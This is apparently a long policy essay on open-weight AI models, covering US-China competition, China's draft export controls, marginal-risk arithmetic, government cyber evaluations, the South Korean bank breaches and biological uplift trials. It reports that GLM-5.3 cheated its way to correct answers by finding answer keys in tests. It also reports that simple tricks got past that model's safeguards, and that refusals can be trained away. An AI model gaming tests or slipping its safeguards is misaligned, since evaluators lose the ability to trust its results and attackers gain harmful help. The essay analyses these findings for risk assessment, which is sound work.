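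These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows the real values of $e$ and $\mu$. The model also assumes that the race has a single finishing line and that precautions always slow a company down. Some precautions don't, such as guarding weights against theft, which also protects a company's lead.

### Whether there is a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has spent years criticising the way people talk about an AI race. In 2018 he and Stephen Cave warned that this talk is risky even if no race is under way. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) explains that such talk is dangerous because people who think they are in a race come to see ethical and safety concerns as impediments, and rivals stop talking to each other.

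His recent criticism goes further. In a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length, he calls the story of a US-China race for global dominance largely a fiction. He argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that mostly people in the West describe Chinese AI development this way. Many of them, he says, stand to gain from the investment and looser regulation that the story helps justify. He thinks the real race to AGI is between companies, most of them based in the United States. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites his conclusion that the narrative is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

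There is good evidence that Americans use the race with China to argue about domestic rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a May 2025 Senate hearing where senators from both parties spoke of beating China and OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". OpenAI has also used competition with China to argue against copyright rules.

However, China could be racing even if some people have a motive to exaggerate the race. Several years before the present dispute, it set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. That goal could mean having the strongest AI industry rather than reaching superintelligence first and dominating everyone else. Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about the present, China may come to feel it has to race because Americans keep saying it already is.

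Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as governments and AI companies, provides some indirect evidence on how a race might go. According to *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), players usually portrayed China as at least as careful about safety as the United States, and AI companies as less responsible than either. The researchers worry most about a country that is falling behind, which might attack recklessly when it sees its rival is about to deploy a transformative system. The games show what the players expect of China, which may be quite different from what Chinese officials would do.

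### Restraint and verification

A common reply to calls for restraint is that whoever breaks a promise gains an advantage if nobody can check it. In the racing model, for example, suppose that both teams in the first example promise total safety, but one secretly lowers its safety level to 0.8. That team finishes first 68% of the time, and its chance of building a working AI rises from 50% to 54%. The honest team's chance falls from 50% to 32%, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 14%.

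Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to be safer than they would be alone, but they don't explain how to enforce the agreement. Amodei fears that China might secretly train a model for its army, which is a practical example of this enforcement problem.

An agreement to withhold certain open weights would be easier to check than most, because a developer that breaks it has to make the weights available for others to download. Countries could start with such an agreement, but it would do nothing about secret military models, which Amodei considers the greater danger.

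Inspections of closed models would help with that, but they would also tell each side how capable the other is. In the racing model, when teams already know their own capability, learning their rivals' can raise or lower the chance of disaster. With $\mu=1$, the chance stays at 67% at enmity 1 and falls from 56% to 42% at enmity 0.5. With $\mu=2$, where cutting corners gains a team less, it rises from 33% to 42% at enmity 1. But secrecy makes trust harder to build, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge. Inspectors could perhaps limit both problems by checking a rival's precautions without reporting how well its models perform.

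### Why Chinese developers publish their weights

Chinese developers and scholars often explain open weights as a way to make up for what China lacks. In May DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that China had only 5% of America's computing power, which put it two years behind. He also said it still takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. Cheung and Wang (2026) explain in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that publishing helps because developers around the world improve the model at their own expense, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to it directly.

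Scarce chips also make it hard for a startup to serve customers while training its next model. If the startup publishes a model's weights, other companies can supply the computing power to run it.

Reputation is another reason to release open weights. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said that the company kept its flagship model closed in 2024 and that its leaders changed their minds after seeing what R1 did for DeepSeek. Li said that openness made a company famous and that some of the new users would pay for its hosted service. A company had to "expand the cake first and then take a bite of it". Li added that Americans would not accept a hosted service from a Chinese company, so Zhipu could not enter the American market without open weights.

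Not every Chinese company agrees. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Baidu's chief executive was one of China's strongest advocates of closed models until the company published its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025 (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, *Beyond DeepSeek*, 2025). Chinese media reported in January 2026 that Alibaba's engineers wanted to release weights in full, while its managers cared more about revenue from the hosted service. Alibaba later kept the strongest Qwen 3.6 model closed, then published the weights of its Qwen 3.8 "Max" models and asked outside hosts for a share of their revenue. These changes are easier to explain as business decisions than as steps in a government plan.

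The Chinese government has its own reasons to support openness. Gu Lingyun of Beijing University described open weights as "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty" at a roundtable held by a court within China's Supreme People's Court. Chinese banks, ministries and military units that hold a model's weights can run it offline on secret data, and no provider can cut them off. Hugging Face's chief executive made much the same argument after the July breach.

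Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, is more open about influence abroad. Zhang and a co-author write that countries that accept Chinese models as a public good will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it". This is evidence for the House chairmen's fear of dependence, although a professor's article is not government policy.

A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of the largest models changes little for China's security, because most people lack the computing power to use them on a threatening scale, and the United States, which has it, already has stronger models. That may reassure officials in Beijing, but it is less reassuring for a hospital elsewhere that hackers might attack, since Saxe points out that a hacker can run GLM-5.2 on eight high-end chips.

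### Xi's speech and the debate about control

Xi Jinping spoke in favour of both openness and control at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) called on countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". He also asked them to adopt laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI "always under human control", and to refine measures against "loss of control". He objected to countries that stretch the idea of national security too far in AI, presumably with the United States in mind.

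Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher, argues in Tech Policy Press that the Chinese government hasn't yet decided how to balance development and security. He disagrees with observers who concluded that Xi had committed China to open weights. The phrase about open source they relied on goes back to a 2017 plan, before modern language models existed, and Chinese leaders routinely insist on development and security together without saying which comes first. The government could have stopped the release of Kimi K3 and did not, so officials evidently found the risk acceptable.

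Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, one of five specialists in DigiChina's *Forum*, knows of no earlier speech in which Xi applied the words "loss of control" specifically to AI. She is not sure he meant the same thing by them as Western safety researchers do. The day before the speech, the Party's main theory journal published an essay that seemed to take a broader view of human control, which included preserving people's judgement and power as they come to rely on machines. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group thinks a practical reason for the change in tone is that Chinese leaders can no longer treat the dangers of the most capable models as remote, as they could while their own models lagged.

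Chinese scholars have made more specific proposals. Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers at the court's roundtable in May:

- Developers of basic, general-purpose models would only have to register them.
- Frontier models would need a security assessment and would face export controls.
- Developers would not publish core technology that affects national security, or would publish it only within strict limits.

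Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that developers would be banned from publishing, including any that could help someone make parts of a biological or chemical weapon or find weaknesses in computer systems. The proposals come from academics, but by late July a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV was explaining the idea of tiers to the public.

Officials in Beijing may think they can wait for a danger to appear before they act. Chinese experts told Webster that the Americans will probably meet any unexpected danger from AI first, because their models are about six months ahead. China could then stop its next open release. This plan works for dangers that appear in any advanced model, but much less well for those that depend on people having the weights, such as a criminal training away a model's refusals, because closed American models would not reveal them.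 China would also get less warning as its models catch up.

Webster thinks a serious cyberattack or a demonstration that AI can help make a pathogen could change Beijing's mind, but that fear of dissidents probably won't, because the state already watches the domestic internet closely. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego told Shen (2026) that China might reach the same conclusion about the most dangerous models as the United States did about Mythos. But CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) warns that nobody can measure dangerous capabilities reliably, so officials may misjudge which models are too dangerous to release openly and learn of the mistake only after a model has spread.

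Chinese state media present restricting open-weight models as an American habit. Su (2026), in *Nvidia and 20-plus companies warn against ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, quotes Shen Yi, a Fudan University professor, as saying that closed models serve monopolistic capital and harm innovation. Su recommends openness as the way to ease American anxiety. China proposed its own restrictions less than three months after the article appeared.

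### The draft export controls of 16 October

In early July Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options went as far as barring public release. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) compares the idea to the controls the United States imposed on Anthropic's models a month earlier.

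On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to the country's list of controlled exports. The draft would ban exports of 14 of them and require a licence for the other 26, according to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities.

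AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) sets out what the draft would leave alone:

- Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, even when the models contain restricted technology.
- Technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt.
- Open-source exports would get simplified licensing, as would Chinese companies that run their own computing centres abroad.

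The exemption for public technology means that the controls would mainly affect models that developers have yet to publish. But publishing first doesn't seem to be enough to escape the rules, because open-source exports would then need no licensing procedure. Exporters had to register certain transfers from the day of the announcement, while the ministries collected comments until 15 November. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). So the rules immediately added paperwork but did not close off open release.

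The White House's testing framework covers closed models and exempts open ones. The Chinese draft does nearly the opposite, focusing on models that leave the developer's control and exempting hosted services. The irreversibility argument favors the Chinese rule, since a developer can still monitor or shut down a hosted service.

Safety may not be the main purpose of the controls, though. The commerce ministry says they are partly meant to prevent misuse, such as software that writes and modifies its own attack code. But the same draft adds solar power technology and some gene therapies, where the obvious aim is to protect Chinese industry. Arcesati had asked in July whether talk of export controls came from concern about AI safety or from fear of losing know-how, and the draft doesn't make clear which it is.

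### What importing countries want

Most countries have no frontier developer, so they must get advanced AI from abroad. *The Rise of Sovereign AI* describes their basic fear that a foreign government will cut off a technology they have come to need. The United States showed that this could happen in June, when it issued an order against Anthropic's models. According to Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, this was the first time the country had applied export controls to an AI model instead of the chips used for training.

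Others quickly offered alternatives. The next day Z.AI released GLM-5.2 under a licence with almost no conditions and promised access without borders. A day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The American order probably affected how the developers presented these models more than whether they built them, since a capable model takes more than two days to build. The article nonetheless treats all three as responses to the order.

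At a panel in Washington later that month, the technology policy expert Saif Khan predicted that much of the world would now prefer Chinese open weights to American frontier models, "at least on the margin" (Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026)). Governments have already started building on Chinese open weights. Singapore's national AI programme, for instance, used Qwen as the base for a recent model.

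Countries that import AI also ask what they will have to give later in return for free models. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, compares Chinese developers to the American internet companies that gave away email and social networks. Users of those services gave the companies their data and attention in return. A ministry that runs Alibaba's Qwen on its own servers gives Alibaba neither, so the company would have to make money in another way, such as selling the ministry cloud services.

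A separate article in Lawfare bases its warning on Ethiopia's telephone network, which Chinese companies helped to build. Ethiopia needed years, and a second Chinese supplier, to regain some bargaining power. The article likens open weights to the subsidised equipment that got the first supplier into the market, because weights are useless without the other things needed to run them. It is right that a country needs more than the weights, but a ministry can download a second model, which Ethiopia could not do with a telephone network.

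With open weights, a country can run a model without relying on the developer's service, but it still depends on the companies that make AI chips. *The Rise of Sovereign AI* argues that there are no good substitutes for these companies. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* therefore suggests thinking of sovereignty as "AI agency", the ability to make choices in the national interest. It expects countries to arrange reliable access to foreign models and also to build some capacity at home in case that access fails, often by adapting foreign open models.

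The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) compares using a closed model to renting property and using an open one to owning it. Its author, Hrant Kostanyan, works for Reflection, which develops open models and so benefits from the comparison. It might be fairer to add that a country can own an open model without being able to build the next one.

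This is why the Chinese draft matters even to countries that have never had trouble with Beijing. If a health ministry uses an American model through the developer's service, Washington can end that access in a day. If the ministry switches to downloaded Chinese weights, it can keep them, but the next version's weights might need an export licence. The draft would still let the ministry use that version through the developer's website or programming interface, but it would then depend on a foreign service again. Importing countries trust that kind of access least and want downloadable weights most. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS, in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, sees the draft as a sign that China may be moving away from its long support for open weights.

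China is offering developing countries other help. Twenty-nine countries joined its new World AI Cooperation Organization as founding members in July, and Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years and an AI weather warning system for 30 countries. He did not promise that Chinese companies would keep publishing their best models. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina expects the offer to appeal to the many countries without a frontier developer, but doubts that China would put its promises of diversity and equality ahead of its own political preferences. She gives the example of Taiwan, which is building a model on local data to depend less on Chinese ones, a kind of sovereignty Beijing is unlikely to welcome.

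### What the US-China talks cover

The United States and China have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. In September 2026, the month Xi visited the White House, they also set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other, as AsiaOne reports. None of these steps limits what either country's developers may publish. As the summit opened, Hedlin wrote that what to do about increasingly capable open weights had received surprisingly little attention.

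The channel for reporting incidents could still help if criminals used a Chinese open model to attack American hospitals. Chinese officials could tell the Americans what they knew about the model, and both governments could warn other likely targets. But neither could recall the weights. Incident reporting suits accidents that someone can still contain, so for open weights the two countries would need to agree on measures before release.

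Lu thinks AI safety may be one of the few subjects on which American and Chinese interests are starting to overlap. An agreement on open weights has some basis, because Huang's proposed list and Amodei's proposed tests both cover biological weapons and cyberattacks. The two governments could begin by comparing how they test for those dangers, without first agreeing on who is racing or who is ahead. They would find it much harder to agree on how dangerous a model must be before its developer has to keep the weights private, because China relies more heavily on open release and would give up more.

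## How much danger a release adds

Two governments that wanted to agree on which models must stay closed would need a way to compare the danger of one release with another. Marginal risk is the right comparison, provided that it also counts what defenders gain. As a formula:

$$M = H_1 - H_0 - D$$

A release changes the expected harm by $M = H_1 - H_0 - D$. Here $H_1$ is the expected harm from attackers if the developer publishes the weights and defenders don't use them, $H_0$ is the expected harm if the developer keeps the weights private, and $D$ is the harm that defenders prevent because they can download the model. If $M$ is positive, the release increases the expected harm.

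Suppose hackers would cause $1 billion of damage a year without a model's release and $1.2 billion with it. If defenders use the model to prevent $150 million of damage a year, the release adds $50 million of damage overall. If they prevent $250 million, the release reduces damage by $50 million.

$H_0$ has to include the harm attackers could do with closed models they can trick and open models other developers are about to publish, as well as the harm they do today. People often count only today's harm. If an equally good model would have come out three months later anyway, the release in the first example adds about $12 million of harm in total, rather than $50 million a year indefinitely.

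$D$ covers only what defenders could not have done through a closed provider, so it is easy to overstate. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 counts towards $D$ for the days before OpenAI gave the company trusted access, but counts much less after that.

Nobody can give values to all three terms for a real model, but the formula still helps sort the evidence. For example, a test of hacking ability provides some evidence about $H_1$ and almost none about $D$.

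### The moving baseline

Every release changes the baseline for the next one. Suppose ten successive releases each raise the expected harm by 5% over its level before that release. Together they raise it by about 63%, because $1.05^{10} \approx 1.63$. The tenth alone adds nearly 8% of the original harm, because its 5% applies to a total that the other nine have already raised.

Reviewers could prevent this drift by measuring every release against the same fixed date and capping the total increase. Under a cap of 25%, the first four releases would pass, with a combined increase of 22%, and the fifth would fail because it would take the total to 28%. But the fifth developer would then be blocked mostly because of risk that others created, and it can point out that the first four models will stay in circulation whatever happens to its own.

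The 63% figure holds only if each model is more capable than the last. Ten equally capable models would add little more danger than the first alone, because an attacker needs only one. Defenders can also lower the baseline. If their repairs cut the expected harm by 5% after every release, the total would end about 2% below where it began. A fixed baseline therefore works only if someone also keeps measuring how well defenders are doing, which is harder than testing a model.

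### What the government tests found

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, days before the planned release of its weights. They published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

The ExploitBench benchmark gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, and it earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code on the target machine. The Decoder reports scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3, 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, while the American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

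The institutes also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got to step 11 on average, Kimi K3 to step 17 and the best American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

For $H_0$, it is better to compare Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2, which attackers could already download, than with the American models, as most coverage did. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and the public can't use them in that state, so that comparison is little use for estimating marginal risk. Compared with GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 added about eight percentage points on exploits and six steps on the network attack. Its own safeguards did not stop it from attempting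 either task.

One success in ten attempts is also a very rough measurement, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If it is 10%, an attacker who can try ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, so even an unreliable model is dangerous to a target that doesn't notice the failures. Nobody was monitoring the simulated network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access. They ran a limited set of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench.

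### GLM-5.3

By September, Z.AI's GLM-5.3 had replaced Kimi K3 as the open-weight model that worried people most. CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September and, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, found it to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date.

Other testers agree that GLM-5.3 was a large step up. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security research firm Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Counting an attack as completed after one success is a generous standard, but the result was still the best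 Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

GLM-5.3 also ignored instructions in some of Irregular's other tests, as described in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). A model that finds the answer key can score well without having the skill being tested, so testers need to check how it got each answer. Cheating matters less to a hacker, who can use any route into a real network.

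The most alarming account, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reports that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own, as Claude Mythos Preview could five months earlier. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) puts GLM-5.3 slightly behind Mythos, while the House chairmen call the two comparable. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

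Anthropic competes with Z.AI and has asked for mandatory testing, so it has an interest in this result. But the result is plausible, because CAISI had already found that the safeguards of the previous model, GLM-5.2, allowed it to help develop exploits. The result also matters more for marginal risk than another benchmark score would, because publishing the weights would add little risk if attackers could trick Claude as easily as GLM-5.3. If they can't, many of them gain an ability that no closed service would give them, without spending the few thousand dollars it costs to train the safeguards away.

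Z.AI's reply is about $D$. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company presented the model as a shield for defenders and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the safety evaluation with Z.AI's security partners lasted two weeks. Two weeks is long enough to find serious bugs in some important programs, but not to get the fixes to everyone who runs them.

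### The South Korean bank breaches

Benchmarks don't measure whether criminals will use a model. The House chairmen cite South Korea as an early warning. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several Korean banks and other financial companies. Regulators eventually confirmed incidents at 16 companies, which exposed the personal information of roughly 100,000 people, according to *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026).

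CrowdStrike published the main investigation, *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), on 7 October. The company traced the attacks to one internet address, which hosted a copy of ARTEX, a free Chinese tool that tests networks by attacking them. An open folder at that address held a document of instructions for a language model, and the document mentioned a second address in Hong Kong. The attacker had left more folders open to the public at the second address, with ARTEX settings and records of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

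ARTEX sends its questions to a separate language model that the user chooses, which can be ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek, and acts on the answers. According to *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026), this attacker mainly used DeepSeek v4.1-flash, and ran some Claude Code sessions on GLM-5.3 and on Grok 4.6, an American model.

#### What the model contributed

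When Moon asked Adam Meyers, who oversees the CrowdStrike team, what the AI had enabled this fairly unskilled attacker to do, Meyers answered, "All of it." The tools found weak points in websites and carried out SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form that should accept only ordinary text. Meyers told reporters that AI let one person attack many targets in a very short time.

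But SQL injection is one of the oldest attacks on the web, and the defences against it are well known. The attacker got in through neglected side systems, such as a service that loan brokers used to check applications and a system for employees' phones. Meyers said some institutions may have tested their central banking systems and left these out. He blamed "poor hygiene" for the attacks' success. The case suggests that a model can greatly increase the number of people able to exploit careless security, but it doesn't show that a model can defeat good security.

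The damage may go beyond the stolen records. Demand deposits at the five largest banks fell about 3% in 11 days, from 675.5 trillion won to 655.4 trillion, according to *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* (Park, 2026). Deposits move for many reasons, so some of the drop may be unrelated to the hacks.

#### What remains unknown

Investigators have not established who carried out the bank cyberattacks. CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* that a user in one session asked for a CV giving the age 26 and a home in Guangdong province, but had first entered a birth date that would make them 19. Korean police have not ruled out that a group was responsible.

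It is also unclear how much open weights contributed to the attack. CrowdStrike thinks the attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a company that resells access to models, according to Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026). If the reseller ran its own copy of the weights, publishing them made the service possible. If it passed the requests on to DeepSeek, the attacker was using a hosted model that DeepSeek could have monitored, and the attack could have happened even if the weights had never been published.

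Claude's role is just as uncertain. Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026), a Reuters story, reports the attacker asked Claude where criminals sell stolen Korean data. But some Claude Code sessions ran on other companies' models, and the published accounts don't identify which model answered.

Whether the Korean breaches count towards the marginal risk of DeepSeek's release depends on what the attacker would have done without it. The attacker might have done the same damage by connecting ARTEX to a closed model. But the closed model's provider might have noticed attacks on one bank after another and closed the account. Attackers can also use both kinds of model. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026) describes an earlier campaign, discovered in June, that did so against government and financial systems in four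 countries.

The developer of ARTEX stopped publishing it after the attacks and took down its GitHub page, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). Anyone who already had a copy could keep using it, just as people can keep using model weights they have downloaded.

### Trials of biological uplift

Researchers can't wait for a comparable case in biology, so they run trials. They randomly assign people to use either a language model and the internet or the internet alone, then measure the uplift, which is the difference in how well the two groups do.

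For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices attempt a series of harmless tasks in a laboratory in the summer of 2025. Together, the tasks resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. In the group with access to leading models of the time, 5.2% (about four people) finished the whole series, compared with 6.6% (about five people) in the group without access.

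The group with models did better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but even this could have been chance. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore rules out an enormous effect for those models and those people, but the models could have done anything from slightly hindering novices to more than doubling their chance of success.

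A trial with no laboratory work gave a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio and other organisations, gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer, some of which took many hours. Those with models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four problem sets for which expert scores were available. Models may be much better at supplying knowledge than at teaching people to handle cells and liquids, which would explain both results.

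Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a smaller trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. The group with Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as the group without a model, and a group with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.7 times as high. Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 needed the company's stricter safeguards, so it turned them on.

The best-known trials from 2024 found much less. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024) found no significant difference between attack plans that teams made with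 and without a model. These results were reasonable grounds for doubting that the models of 2023 were dangerous, but they provide very little evidence about a model released in late 2026.

#### Why an older trial may not predict a newer model

Trials are slow compared with the pace of new model releases. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. By the end of 2026, the models its participants had used were more than a year old.

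A study that finds no uplift also may not show how close participants came to succeeding. Suppose a job has five steps, and a novice has the same chance of getting through each. If that chance is 55%, about 5% of novices finish the job, which is close to what the laboratory trial found. The share who finish rises to 17% if the chance is 70% a step, and to 59% if it is 90%. Steady improvement on each step would therefore barely change the share who finish at first, then raise it quickly.

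The participants may also not have got the most out of their models. In the computer-based trial, models alone often did better than novices using them. A newer model that prompts users for photographs, detects mistakes and gives the next step could help a novice more, even if it were no better at biology. People with laboratory training are also a concern. They may need help with only one or two difficult steps, and a trial of novices will not measure that.

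Trials can also exaggerate the danger. Participants get their equipment and materials from the researchers, whereas an attacker has to obtain them without attracting attention. An attacker also has to do more than produce a virus.

#### From uplift to marginal risk

A trial that compares a model with the internet alone would not give the marginal risk of publishing weights, even if the trial were perfect. For $H_0$, the comparison should be with a world that already has closed models. About 90% of participants in the computer-based trial reported little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the models' safeguards. If a determined person can get the same help from a closed model, publishing the weights of an equally capable one adds less risk. But closed developers have since tightened their biological safeguards, which makes the added risk larger again. In 2026, CAISI found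 that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it was compared with.

The harm from any uplift depends heavily on how likely a successful attack was to begin with. Suppose an attack would kill 30 million people, about as many as Covid, and models make it 1.4 times as likely to succeed. If the yearly chance without models was one in 10,000, the uplift adds 1,200 expected deaths a year. If it was one in 100, the uplift adds 120,000. The trials provide some evidence about the size of the uplift but none about the original chance, so people who accept the same results can still disagree a hundredfold about the danger.

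### Attack and defence in software

In software, $D$ could be large enough to outweigh the help to attackers. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the think tank CNAS, argues that whether AI favours attackers or defenders depends on the tool and partly on how people deploy it.

The balance depends on how fast defenders can find a flaw, write a fix and install it on every machine that needs it. Models have greatly sped up the search for flaws. Fasano and colleagues say that the trusted defenders who got early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Models can also help write fixes, although someone still has to check them. Installing the fixes often takes longest. A browser updates itself within days, but a hospital may leave an old scanner unpatched for years because an update could interrupt treatment.

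Publishing a fix can help attackers for a while, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. They then need only a working attack, and ExploitBench measures how well a model can build one from a known flaw. A model that does this well leaves people less time to install the update. So a release like GLM-5.3 is worst for organisations that update slowly and nearly harmless to those that update at once.

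In July, after comparing earlier open-weight models with the frontier, UK AISI warned that defenders had "a short window to prepare" (quoted in Import AI, 2026). Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that this window is about half a year, which is ample time to secure a browser but far too little for the scanner.

Some defenders can't use the window because they have no access to the best closed models. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models best at exploiting flaws. A large bank can register more easily than a volunteer who maintains a small program. In South Korea, Yegaram Savings Bank reported about 40,000 victims and Shinhan, one of the country's five major commercial banks, reported about 25,000.

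Regulation can also be an obstacle. Korean rules keep banks' internal networks separate from outside networks, and officials have been discussing since June whether to relax them so that banks can use outside AI services to look for weaknesses. An open-weight model on a bank's own servers could in principle do some of this work without sending data outside. That would add to $D$, but only if the bank used the model to check the brokers' loan service as well as its main systems, because the banks' problem in September was at least partly that nobody was looking for weaknesses.

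### Attack and defence in biology

Defenders have far less to gain from a release in biology, at least in the short run, because people can't be protected as quickly as software can be updated. The first Covid vaccines won approval a record 11 months or so after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and most of the world waited longer for doses. Governments and vaccine developers have since set a goal of 100 days, but an outbreak that doubles every ten days grows about a thousandfold in that time.

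A model could shorten the computer-based part of this work, such as designing a vaccine. It does much less for clinical trials, factories and distribution, which take up most of the time. Some legitimate researchers lack access, because a closed provider may block a vaccine designer's question about how a virus escapes immunity. But these researchers usually belong to a university or company that a provider can check, and there are fewer of them than people who maintain computers. Trusted access should therefore work better for biologists than for programmers.

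The most useful defences don't depend on open weights. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, and governments can monitor sewage for new pathogens and stockpile protective equipment. These measures lower both $H_0$ and $H_1$, and would make a release safer whoever published it.

A developer that publishes a general-purpose model releases its hacking and biological abilities together, so the decision to publish has to account for both. Suppose a release saves $50 million a year in damage from hacking, as in the example at the start, but also adds a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a pandemic that kills 30 million people. The added risk amounts to 300 expected deaths a year. At $10 million a life, which is near the figure American agencies use to weigh regulations, those deaths cost $3 billion a year, or 60 times the saving.

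The release would break even only if it raised the annual chance of a pandemic by no more than about one in six million. A trial with 153 participants, or even 153,000, could not detect a change that small. So for a model that might give real help with a pathogen, the decision depends less on the measured uplift than on how much unmeasured risk people will accept.

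## Whether a model can be made safe before its weights are released

The pandemic calculation is so unfavourable because releasing a general-purpose model also releases its biological knowledge. If a developer could withhold that knowledge and publish the rest of the model, hospitals would still get their private assistants, and much of the conflict between openness and safety would disappear. In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei wrote that there may be promising ways to make open models safer, including a training method that Anthropic helped to develop. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) treats removing specialised dangerous knowledge as an open research question.

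Anyone with a model's weights can remove its trained refusals with little loss of ability. Lasting protection therefore requires removing the dangerous ability itself.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A model can't provide a fact that it has never been given and can't infer. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how far this protects an open-weight model by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some with texts on dangerous biology and some without.

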